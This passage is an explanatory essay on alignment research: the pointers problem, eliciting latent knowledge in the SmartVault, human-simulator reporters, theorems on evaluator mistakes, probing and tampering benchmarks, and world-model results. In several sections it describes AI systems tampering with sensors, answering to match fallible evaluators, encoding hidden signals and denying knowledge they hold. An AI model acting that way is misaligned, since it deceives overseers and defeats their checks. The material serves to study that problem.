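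The Alice problem is instead to infer someone's beliefs and preferences from their behaviour. *MindPower* (2025) comes closer to this, with tasks in which a robot's model has to detect someone's false belief or infer their unstated goal. People did better overall than the models that process images and text. Some open models beat people when the characters talked about their beliefs and goals, but did much worse when they had to infer these from what they saw.

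*MindHelper* (2026) also considers when a robot should help. In one example, David is looking for an apple in the wrong place, and the robot takes the apple out of the refrigerator and gives it to him. The robot is supposed to stay silent until David's false belief stops him from finding the apple.

### The pointers problem

The bakery and the apple exist in the person's model as well as the machine's. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth, who later co-wrote the theorem about latent variables in the previous section, considers what happens when something a person values has no counterpart in the machine's model. His argument goes roughly as follows:

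1. People care about how things really are, and not only about how things seem to them. Someone who wants a missing friend to be happy wants this to be true even if they will never find out.
2. What they care about consists mostly of latent variables in their own world model, such as other people's happiness, and not of raw sensations.
3. Some of these variables may not correspond to anything in the real world or in the machine's model. For example, a person may care about the happiness of ghosts.
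4. If the machine plans with the person's model, its predictions may be wrong. If it plans with its own, the person's values may be undefined.
5. The machine therefore needs to know which things in its own model, if any, the person's variables refer to.

Translating a programmed goal into a new model raises the same difficulty, but here the old model is in a person's head, so the machine can't read it directly.

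Watching people more closely wouldn't reveal everything they value, because someone may care about strangers whom their choices will never affect. Asking people to compare pictures of possible worlds doesn't work either. Wentworth imagines an AI whose pictures of some worlds with mass killings include news reports of mass graves, while its pictures of others happen not to show the killings. People rank the first group low, and the AI learns to keep mass killings out of the news. If the AI asks people to rank its possible actions instead, they may be unable to predict the consequences.

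### Replies to the argument

The problem doesn't affect every concept. Wentworth accepts that "tree" refers to a real pattern that even an alien could discover, since examining one tree gives information about others. The theorem about latent variables makes this idea precise. Many everyday goals may therefore be easy to translate, and the argument matters most for the goals that are harder to translate.

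A language model's knowledge of what people mean by their words may well solve much of the translation problem. But an agent could understand the word "ghost" and still not know what to do for someone who cares about ghosts if there are none. An agent can also understand a goal without pursuing it, like the mouse that knew where the cheese was and still went to the corner.

Another reply is that people can change their minds. If ghosts don't exist, nobody needs to make them happy, and a machine with a good model of people can predict how believers would react to the news. Abram Demski considers this reply in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), where he imagines someone whose whole morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. On learning that there are no ghosts, they might keep their rules about honesty and family, abandon them, or keep only some. They might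 not trust their first reaction, so predicting it correctly wouldn't be enough to determine what they would want after careful thought.

Demski also separates the pointers problem from the difficulty of identifying values. He cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that many combinations of values and beliefs fit the same behaviour, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't identify the right one. A machine could infer the exact opposite of what someone wants. Alice's machine avoids this only because its designers gave it sensible assumptions about her.

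Demski doubts that translation is the right approach, using depression as an example. People may think of depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists consider it a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI's model contains only the symptoms, and people who can't understand that model want the AI to cure depression. The AI shouldn't merely convince them that depression is gone, but it would also do a poor job if it relied on their cruder model.

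He suggests that the AI should use whatever model people would trust to track depression accurately. People can have good reasons to trust a model they don't understand, just as someone might trust an expert psychiatrist more than themselves to judge how depressed they are. They would need some evidence of the AI's accuracy other than its estimates agreeing with theirs, because the AI could create that agreement by deceiving them.

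## The SmartVault and the problem of asking a system what it knows

People who can't read an AI's world model could still ask the AI questions about it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined why the answers might be false even when the AI's predictions depend on the truth. They wrote their report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what its world model represents about things that people can't observe.

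### A diamond that only looks safe

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and so many controllable parts that its owners don't know how to operate them all, so they leave this to an AI, which works in three steps:

1. A trained network, the *predictor*, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
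2. A second network, trained on people's ratings of such videos, predicts how good each one would look to a person.
3. A search program tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best predicted rating.

The owners can understand a simple plan, such as closing a door on a robber, but they can judge a complicated plan only by its predicted video. Some complicated plans might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The search doesn't rule these plans out, because their predicted video looks just as good as it would if the diamond were safe.

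The cleaning robot had a similar problem, but its model had no variable for hidden dirt. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a robber has covered the lens with a picture, the SmartVault's predictor, by contrast, has to represent the picture in some form. The system therefore already contains the information that would change the owners' minds.

Extra cameras would make deception harder, but the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the system whether the video shows what is really happening.

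### Two reporters with the same training score

To get answers, the designers attach another output, called the *reporter*, to the predictor. The reporter can use the predictor's internal calculations. They train it on cases where people are sure what happened, for instance because a weak AI was operating the vault and any tampering was obvious. They hope it will also answer truthfully about plans that people can't follow.

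Christiano and colleagues test this hope on a simplified case in which the predictor and the humans both reason with *Bayesian networks*. A Bayesian network consists of variables, arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others, and probabilities for those dependencies. The predictor fixes the variables for the early footage and the planned actions, then calculates probabilities for all the others, including the later footage it is predicting. A person who watches the whole video does something similar with a different network.

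Suppose the human network has one variable for the diamond's location, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network instead has one variable for each position (x, y, z), and the value is whatever is at that position. A reporter could translate by searching the positions for the diamond and checking which of the three human values covers its coordinates. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that works this way the *direct translator*.

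A different reporter, the *human simulator*, ignores the position variables. It uses the human network to calculate what a person would conclude from only the footage, the actions and the predicted video.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond in the vault? | Human simulator: is the diamond in the vault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
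| A robber takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber covers the lens with a picture, unnoticed, and takes it | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the top two rows, so both reporters get a perfect score. If people sometimes mislabel a case, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are messier than this. But they want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so one plausible failure is enough to rule a method out. Their argument shows that the simple method can produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

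### Why AI assistants may be unable to explain

Better labels would separate the two reporters, and they could come from a person who operates the vault and tries to fool other people. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will notice nothing, but the operator can label the case correctly. These labels penalise a reporter that imitates the observer, but not one that uses the human network more thoroughly than any observer and checks all 100 weaknesses. That reporter would still miss an attack based on an effect in transistors that no human understands.

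An obvious next step is to have AI assistants teach people about transistors. Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest and do their best. Even so, the teaching may take too much compute, because training adjusts a network in whatever way improves its predictions, whereas an assistant has to reach the same knowledge through steps that a person can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare this with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train. They want a solution that needs only slightly more compute than the unsafe system, so the predictor could still learn things that the assistants can't explain with the compute allowed.

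Christiano and colleagues then consider skipping the explanations and searching directly for the changes to the human network that most improve its predictions. People would adopt the improved network and use it to label the difficult cases. Ontology mismatch can make this approach fail, because the best network for predicting video may have no variables for "diamond" or "robber". People using it could predict every frame and still be unable to label whether the diamond is in the vault.

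*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes several forms a mismatch might take. An AI could describe the world in atoms where people think of solid objects, or predict society using principles that never mention individual people's beliefs. The paper's main concern is a messy mismatch, in which the AI's calculations don't correspond to anything people would recognise as a concept.

The argument depends on the limited budget and on the worst case. Top grandmasters did learn from AlphaZero's chess concepts, although the researchers had selected those concepts because they were teachable. Christiano and colleagues also think people examining an unfamiliar network might quickly recognise which parts correspond to diamonds, but they couldn't describe a procedure that would work for every network. Without one, the designers are again choosing between reporters that give the same answers in training.

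### Remedies that look beyond the answers

Designers can also try to make training favour the direct translator when both reporters answer equally well. Penalising complexity may do this, but only if the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only rules for finding human concepts in the predictor's network. Those rules get longer as the predictor's ontology moves further from the human one, for example if it represents molecules, atoms and fields instead of solid objects, but the model of human reasoning stays the same size. A large enough mismatch would make the human simulator simpler.

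In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A prize meant that a proposal overcame every counterexample ARC had listed so far, not that it solved the problem. ARC also published new counterexamples to the main groups of proposals.

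One group rewarded reporters for being sensitive to the true state of the world. The video can look identical whether the diamond is safe or a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both cases, while the direct translator gives different ones. The designers could therefore reward a reporter whose answers change with the predictor's internal state.

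The counterexample is a human simulator that adds random variation. Suppose a person watching the video would put the chance of a theft at 10%. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and answer "stolen" in 10% of such cases. Its answers then vary with the internal state but are unrelated to whether the diamond is there. Proposals of this kind received only honourable mentions.

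A stronger version requires the answers to be useful to another AI, such as one that tries to work out the predictor's internal state from them. Random answers wouldn't help that AI much. But a reporter could use its answers as a code. When people can't tell the true answer to a question, as is often the case when the question is whether anyone has tampered with the camera, the reporter can give whichever answer conveys the most information to the other AI.

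Another prize-winning proposal, from Sam Marks, requires the reporter to be continuous, so that small changes in the world produce only small changes in its answers. A series of robbers might each raise a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched diamond. The first takes 1 second to raise it, and each later robber takes half as long as the one before. The tenth takes about 0.002 seconds, so the screen goes up between two frames of the video and nobody can see it happen.

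The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone in all ten cases. The human simulator gives the same answer in the first nine but answers "safe" in the tenth, although the ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical. A penalty for sudden changes in the answer would therefore apply to the human simulator.

To apply the penalty, the designers need to know which pairs of situations are almost identical. The natural test is whether the predictor's internal activity is similar in both, but this could fail if the predictor stores information in something like sentences. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "the diamond is not on the pedestal" differ by one word, so their patterns of activity could be similar. The direct translator has to give opposite answers to them, and would then be penalised for reporting honestly.

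Training the predictor to have a smoother representation doesn't clearly help, because the world can change abruptly. A tiny difference in a ball's momentum can determine where it is a few seconds later. ARC had found no definition of continuity that reliably favoured the direct translator.

### The limits of perfect feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) gives a mathematical counterpart to these informal arguments. It defines an answer as *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make a call that is honest but not truthful.

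For very capable agents, honest and truthful answers usually coincide. They are exactly the same if the agent's observations are enough to determine the truth and its decisions are close enough to optimal in every variation of its environment. Rewarding correct answers would then also reward honesty. The problem is the evaluator who decides which answers are correct.

Let Y be the true answer to a question, E the answer the evaluator considers correct, and o everything the agent observes. The agent earns 1 point if its answer matches E and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, somewhere in training,

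the y that maximises P(E = y | o) ≠ the y that maximises P(Y = y | o)

In other words, the agent's best guess about the evaluator differs from its best guess about the truth.

Suppose an agent judges whether code is correct and earns one point when its answer matches the evaluator's verdict. It has learned that the evaluator overlooks a certain kind of subtle bug. It gives one program a 10% chance of being correct and an 80% chance of passing inspection. Answering "correct" earns 0.8 points on average and answering "incorrect" earns 0.2, so the reward favours the dishonest answer. If the evaluator instead made random mistakes on 10% of all code, whatever the bug, the chance of an "incorrect" verdict would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the honest answer would earn more.

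Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that earns the most reward in that training simulates the evaluator and is dishonest about the cases the evaluator gets wrong. The evaluators who thought a robot hand was holding a ball made this kind of mistake, because the hand was only in front of the ball.

Their other main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The best policies in training are therefore the same for an agent that aims for the truth and one that aims to match the evaluator. If the training method may return any agent that performs perfectly in training, it may return the one that aims to match the evaluator. The evaluator's opinion plays the same role here as the wall in CoinRun. Friedl and colleagues derive the theorem from a general result about goal misgeneralisation.

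The "impossibility" theorem shows only that scoring answers alone cannot guarantee honesty. It gives no estimate of how likely a simulator is. It also assumes that the training method does not favour any perfectly performing agent over another. Real training has an inductive bias, and a penalty based on the reporter's internal calculations would deliberately favour some agents over others. The entries in ARC's contest were attempts to find such a penalty.

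The theorem about learnable mistakes doesn't require indifference, but it covers only agents that perform perfectly, and real agents don't. It also requires that the agent's answer affect the reward only through the evaluation. This is reasonable for a weather reporter, whose answers don't change the weather. It is less reasonable for the SmartVault if the reporter's answers help decide which plan the vault carries out and the result of that plan also affects the reward.

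The most important assumption is that reality, the agent's model and the developers' questions all use the same variables. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this sets ontology mismatch aside. In the SmartVault, the predictor would already have a variable for whether the diamond is in the vault. The theorems therefore show that honesty is hard to guarantee even when no translation is needed. If the agent's model has nothing that corresponds to the variable in a question, it isn't even clear what an honest answer would be.

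### Tests on language models

Researchers can only score a method for eliciting knowledge if they know the right answers. Their experiments therefore use facts that people can state and check. These experiments don't test ontology mismatch, but they do show whether researchers can recover the truth from a model's internal activity when its answers don't give it.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would call 14 + 23 = 47 true. They produced 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of 12 question sets and eight base models.

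They then trained *probes*, linear formulas that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. They trained the probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's answer were the same, so a probe could learn to track either one, much as a reporter can learn to translate or to simulate. When tested on Bob's prompts, the probes mostly tracked the correct answer.

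Mallen and colleagues measured success by how often a probe gives a true statement a higher score than a false one. In the most demanding test, they trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's opinions scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method closed 75% of this gap, for a score of just under 0.8. When the questions did not change in difficulty, it closed 89%.

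Probes worked best in the models' middle layers and became less predictable in later ones. Results also depended on the probing method. One method uses almost no labels and looks for a formula that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. It closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on everyone's. Bob's opinions are also consistent in this way, which may be why the method did poorly at distinguishing them from the truth.

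These results are encouraging, because the probes could have learned to predict the model's output and generally didn't. But the largest model had only 12 billion parameters, and the researchers had created Bob's mistakes with a small adjustment to each network. The labels for the probes were also correct, so the probes had no fallible evaluator to imitate. The experiment is a good test of whether the truth can be recovered from a model that gives a wrong answer, but a weaker test of whether a reporter would become a human simulator.

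*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the SmartVault by writing it as computer code. The vault is a list that contains a diamond object. A robber and a protector each run a few lines of code, then three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has overwritten the code for the other two measurements, so all three are positive even though the diamond is gone.

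The researchers tried to turn a network trained to predict the measurements into a detector for the diamond. They had reliable labels only for simple programs without tampering. On the other programs, a good detector should give a higher score when the diamond is there than when the measurements falsely show it. Four techniques did this much better than simple baselines, but none matched a detector trained on the true labels.

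One of the more successful techniques used failed tampering. If the hardness measurement is positive and the shine measurement is negative, something has probably interfered with one of them. The researchers trained a probe to recognise these contradictory cases, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed. This technique was also the best on a set of stories in which an AI has to make a profit or fake evidence of one. On those stories, some simple baselines did worse than chance, rating faked profits above real ones.

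It did not help with programs that pass their tests without being correct, and no technique came close to a detector trained on the true labels there. For example, a function that should add two numbers might double the first instead, which passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. These test results don't contradict each other. Sensor readings wouldn't either if a SmartVault always tampered with every sensor successfully.

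Later experiments hid specific facts inside models. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without using it. The word didn't appear in the training data or the prompt, but the researchers could recover it by questioning the model or by examining its internal activity.

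In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the same researchers and some new colleagues trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers gave an AI auditor various techniques for discovering the secret. In the most effective ones, the auditor wrote the beginning of the model's reply and the model revealed the secret as it continued the text, so the auditor didn't have to look inside the model. This works on a model that has learned to deny something when asked directly, but it is less obviously useful against a human simulator, which would continue the text with whatever a person would believe.

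Methods that use a model's internal activity have also advanced. *MechELK* (2026) locates parts of a network that seem to carry knowledge, intervenes on them to rule out coincidental correlations, then strengthens them to bring the knowledge out. It identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, on the theory that a model has better access to its own internal states than an outside program does. The persona is still a trained reporter, so it could in principle learn to give answers its trainers would believe rather than what the model knows.

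### Where ARC's work stands

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would make significant progress towards a solution or understand clearly why the problem is hard. The Alignment Research Center still describes its research as part of the agenda in their report, but it no longer concentrates on training a reporter. It explains on its blog that it moved to looking for the reason behind a network's output.

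In the SmartVault, the predictor normally predicts a picture of a diamond because there is a diamond in front of the camera. After tampering, it predicts the same picture for a different reason. A program that could recognise the usual reason could raise an alarm whenever the reason was different. It wouldn't need to translate "diamond" into the predictor's ontology, so it might avoid the mismatch. But it might also raise false alarms over harmless changes, such as a new type of lock.

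ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Mallen and colleagues tried a simple version, which learned what activity looked like on Alice's easy questions and measured how much other activity differed from that. In 95% of comparisons, it gave a higher score to one of Bob's hard questions than to one of Alice's. But a general method is a long way off. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner".

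ARC now works mainly on estimating how a network will behave by analysing its calculations instead of running it on samples. Samples often miss rare failures. If a vault's AI tampers with the camera in one case out of 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 random tests will show no tampering. ARC hopes to calculate the probability of such a failure from the network itself and then train the network to reduce that probability.

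So far, ARC can do this only for simple cases. It has a method that estimates the average output of a basic type of network more efficiently than sampling does, when the weights are random and the inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve. *ARC's research agenda*, a critical essay from 2026, describes this as the one concrete result. A trained network is very different from a random one, and Winer acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use the structure that training creates. Someone would also have to specify which outcomes count as failures, which includes distinguishing a good outcome from one that the user merely believes is good. Winer considers this the most neglected part of the agenda.

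Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the work as a bet that every behaviour of a network has an explanation, and that finding it isn't much harder than training the network to behave that way. He thinks the second claim is more likely false than true. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI can replace its researchers. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

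## Whether greater capability makes an agent's model accurate or human-like

Some researchers expect powerful predictors to come to describe the world as people do, which would help the SmartVault's owners, because people and machines learn about the same world. This expectation assumes both that a capable agent's world model must be *accurate*, meaning that its predictions are right, and that an accurate model must be *human-like*, meaning that it uses the concepts people use. But a model can have either property without the other. The SmartVault's predictor may forecast every frame of video without a variable for "diamond", and Alice had ordinary human concepts but falsely believed she couldn't reach the bakery.

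### How an agent's choices reveal its model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must have learned an accurate model of its environment if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent sees the current state in full and can get from any state to any other. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several lists. Its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest list. On every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

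Someone who sets such an agent goals and watches its choices can then calculate an estimate of P, written P̂, with a limited error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.07. With 1,001 sub-goals, it is at most about 0.02.

The proof works by offering the agent a bet. Suppose scrubbing removes a certain stain with probability 0.7, and the stain keeps coming back. The family tells the cleaning robot to scrub it ten times and either succeed at most k times or succeed more than k times. The robot must first choose by turning left for "at most k" or right for "more than k". The chance of winning with "more than k" is 65% if k is 6, but only 38% if k is 7. A perfect robot therefore switches from right to left when k reaches 7, and an observer who sees the switch can infer that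 the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, a switch at 70 would narrow this to between 0.694 and 0.704.

An observer can work out the number from the robot's choices alone, without looking inside it or knowing how it was built. Richens and colleagues conclude that no training method can produce a general agent without a world model. They also tested their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, on agents that failed completely at some goals of every depth. The theorem doesn't cover such agents, but the reconstructed probabilities still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

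The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001 and the other numbers are as in the first example, the error can be almost 0.005, nearly five times P. A robot that knocks over an heirloom once in a thousand passes could meet the theorem's conditions without representing that risk at all.

The guarantee also doesn't hold for agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal at every goal it has to reach with its next action, even though its choices put no useful limit on P. It only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It would choose a brush over a mop whether their success rates were 20% and 10% or 90% and 80%.

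*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state. The extension needs a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two bets would always get at least half of the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing about its world model. The goals refer to the real states, including hidden ones, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, a robot rewarded for clean-looking camera images could produce them perfectly without learning whether there is dirt under the rug.

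### Agents that cope with change

In an earlier result, Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, considered an agent that keeps the same goal while its environment changes. For each change σ, let π_σ be the agent's policy and π*_σ the best possible one. The agent copes well if its expected utility satisfies

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ

If this holds for a large enough set of changes, the agent's policies are enough to reconstruct an approximate *causal model* of its environment, a model of which variables influence others and how strongly. The reconstructed model is exact when δ is zero, and its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

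Suppose a program has to report whether a floor is dirty, and dirt attracts ants. The program can do well by looking for ants, whether it has learned that dirt brings ants or that ants bring dirt. If someone then puts down ant poison, a program with the right causal model will stop treating the absence of ants as a sign of cleanliness, and its reports will stay good. A program that has learned that ants bring dirt will expect cleaner floors, and its reports will get worse.

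The proof again uses the point where the agent's decision switches, this time by mixing two changes. The observer tells the agent that one change will happen with probability q and another with probability 1 − q, then raises q until the decision switches. At that point both decisions are equally good, so if the switch comes at q = 0.25, the new decision's advantage under the first change must be three times its disadvantage under the second. Each switch point gives an equation of this kind, and enough of them determine the causal model.

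Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which is true of a program that reports on dirt but not of a robot that sweeps it up. They also assume that the agent is told what has changed. But coping with change takes more knowledge than achieving new goals in a fixed environment. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can use the transition probabilities to plan perfectly without knowing which of two simultaneous variables, such as dirt and ants, causes the other.

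These theorems are compatible with the earlier failures. The network that predicted orbits without Newton's law pursued no goals, so neither theorem applies to it. The taxi network trained on shortest routes would have needed a model much closer to a real map to handle every detour and destination.

### A strong player with a narrow model

MuZero matched the superhuman strength of AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero plans with the real rules of the game, but MuZero has to learn its own model. Training runs this model several steps ahead and compares its predictions of the reward, the value of the position and the moves that a search rated best with targets from actual play. The model doesn't have to predict the next image or board, so it can leave out anything that doesn't affect those three predictions.

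*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how far such a model can be trusted. The researchers trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple games: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander and Breakout. The model predicted the rewards of the agent's own behaviour almost perfectly over short stretches, but its error grew over longer ones. The researchers then checked every possible sequence of four or eight actions from a sample of situations. The model's predictions were worse for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

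This limits what the agent can discover by planning. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were bad at evaluating the better strategies that the same agents learned later. An agent with such a model could consider a better plan and reject it because of a bad prediction.

MuZero's search normally favours moves to which its learned policy assigns high probability. Jinke He and colleagues removed this guidance and evaluated positions using simulated play inside the model. In Cart Pole this worked to some degree, though much less well than the same search using the real rules instead of the learned model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely. The guidance had kept the search to plans like those seen in training, where the model was accurate.

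An agent can play well with a model that is wrong about most of what the agent could do. The theorems don't apply to MuZero because it has only one goal in each game and practises it in a fixed environment. The tests covered small games, so they don't show how large the errors are in MuZero's model of Go. If engineers gave any of these agents a new goal and relied on its model to plan for it, the search would lead to the plans whose outcomes the model predicts least accurately.

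### What behaviour in one environment leaves open

The observer in the theorems can set any goal or make any change, but people usually see an agent act in only a few kinds of situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well people can predict from this what the agent will do elsewhere. In the paper's main example, an AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The AI has learned exactly how often patients recover with each treatment. It then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level.

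Bellot and colleagues constructed two causal models that agree about everything the AI has seen. Working through their equations gives these recovery rates:

| AI's causal model | Treatment A, usual patients | Treatment B, usual patients | Treatment A, with the second drug | Treatment B, with the second drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

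An AI with the first model will keep prescribing treatment B, and one with the second will switch to treatment A. Only one of them can be right, although both have behaved identically until now. So even an AI that makes no mistakes in the original hospital may be inaccurate in the next one.

There is also a proof that if the AI knows something has changed but not how, people can't use its past behaviour to rule out any decision. Watching it in several environments helps, because fewer models fit all the evidence. But some beliefs stay hidden however long people watch, including whether the AI thinks a patient from another group would have done equally well. If the AI has learned a goal that only correlates with the intended one, the range of possible decisions is even wider.

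### Concepts that any good predictor might need

Even if an agent is general enough for its model to be accurate, the theorems don't require it to think in human terms, because the observer supplies the list of states. An observer may be able to work out the exact probability of getting from "stained" to "clean" from the robot's choices, while the robot itself represents both states as patterns of reflected light.

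The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, set out in John Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), gives a reason to expect AI agents to share human concepts. It holds that, for most physical systems, a small summary contains all the information that matters far away, that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that a wide range of other minds would learn them too. From across the room, a rug's size, colour and position matter, but the position of each fibre doesn't. An agent predicting what happens in the room therefore has good reason to track the rug rather than each fibre.

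Wentworth and Lorell proved a theorem about when one agent's concept must have a counterpart in another's model. They call a latent variable Λ *natural* if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that Λ accounts for everything that connects two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). The second, redundancy, is that Λ can be worked out from either part alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The temperature of a gas is an example.

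The colour of a bicycle is redundant over small patches of a photograph of its frame, because any one patch reveals it. The colour probably doesn't mediate between the patches, since they also share lighting.

A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the parts of a thing are related, and also the largest variable that each part determines on its own. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that different minds would arrive at it because of both properties. A system that can pass only a little information from its inputs to its predictions will tend to keep the smallest adequate summary. One that has to cope when some inputs fail will tend to track information that several inputs share. If two minds each have a natural latent over the same parts, the two latents are equivalent.

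They also point to children, who can learn a word from a handful of examples. A child who hears "rug" twice can't have ruled out every strange meaning the word might have, so the child must already have had a short list of likely concepts.

The natural abstraction hypothesis goes well beyond what the theorem proves, since many parts of the world have no natural latent between them. The theorem also assumes that both minds make the same predictions about those parts, which isn't guaranteed, as MuZero's model shows. A natural concept can also have an unclear boundary, as the diamond maximiser's trouble with carbon-14 illustrates. "Rug" is a good candidate for a natural abstraction, but "clean enough for guests" depends on a fact about the family that isn't reflected in the rest of the room.

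### Do networks converge on one description?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

Their main test used 1,024 pictures with captions. A vision network processes the pictures and a language model processes the captions. For each item, the researchers find the ten nearest neighbours in each network's internal representation and count how many are the same. The score, averaged over all items, is

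(1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

where N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are item i's neighbours in the two networks, n is the number of items and k is 10. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, but the best scores were only about 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

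They also used measures that compare whole sets of distances. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that scores on these measures rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks have more numbers in each representation, which produces more chance similarity. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so a high score by chance is more likely.

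Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and measuring how much similarity remained. They then repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of networks. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one widely used global measure, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour score. They concluded that as networks become more capable, they become more similar in which things they represent as close to each other, but not in how close.

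*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers linked all the items in each network's representation by the shortest possible set of connections and counted how many connections two networks shared. This overlap also generally grew with capability. When they required the lengths of the shared connections to match too, the trend flattened, both for close neighbours and for the full set of connections.

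Two encoders can give a state the same nearest neighbours but different distances to them, and this can affect what an agent does. The cleaning robot in the first section compared each plan's predicted result with a target and added a small penalty for using time or battery. Two encoders might both place a swept floor nearest to the target and a dusty corner second. If one of them places the corner almost as close as the swept floor, its robot will leave the dust, because the penalty for sweeping outweighs the small reduction in distance.

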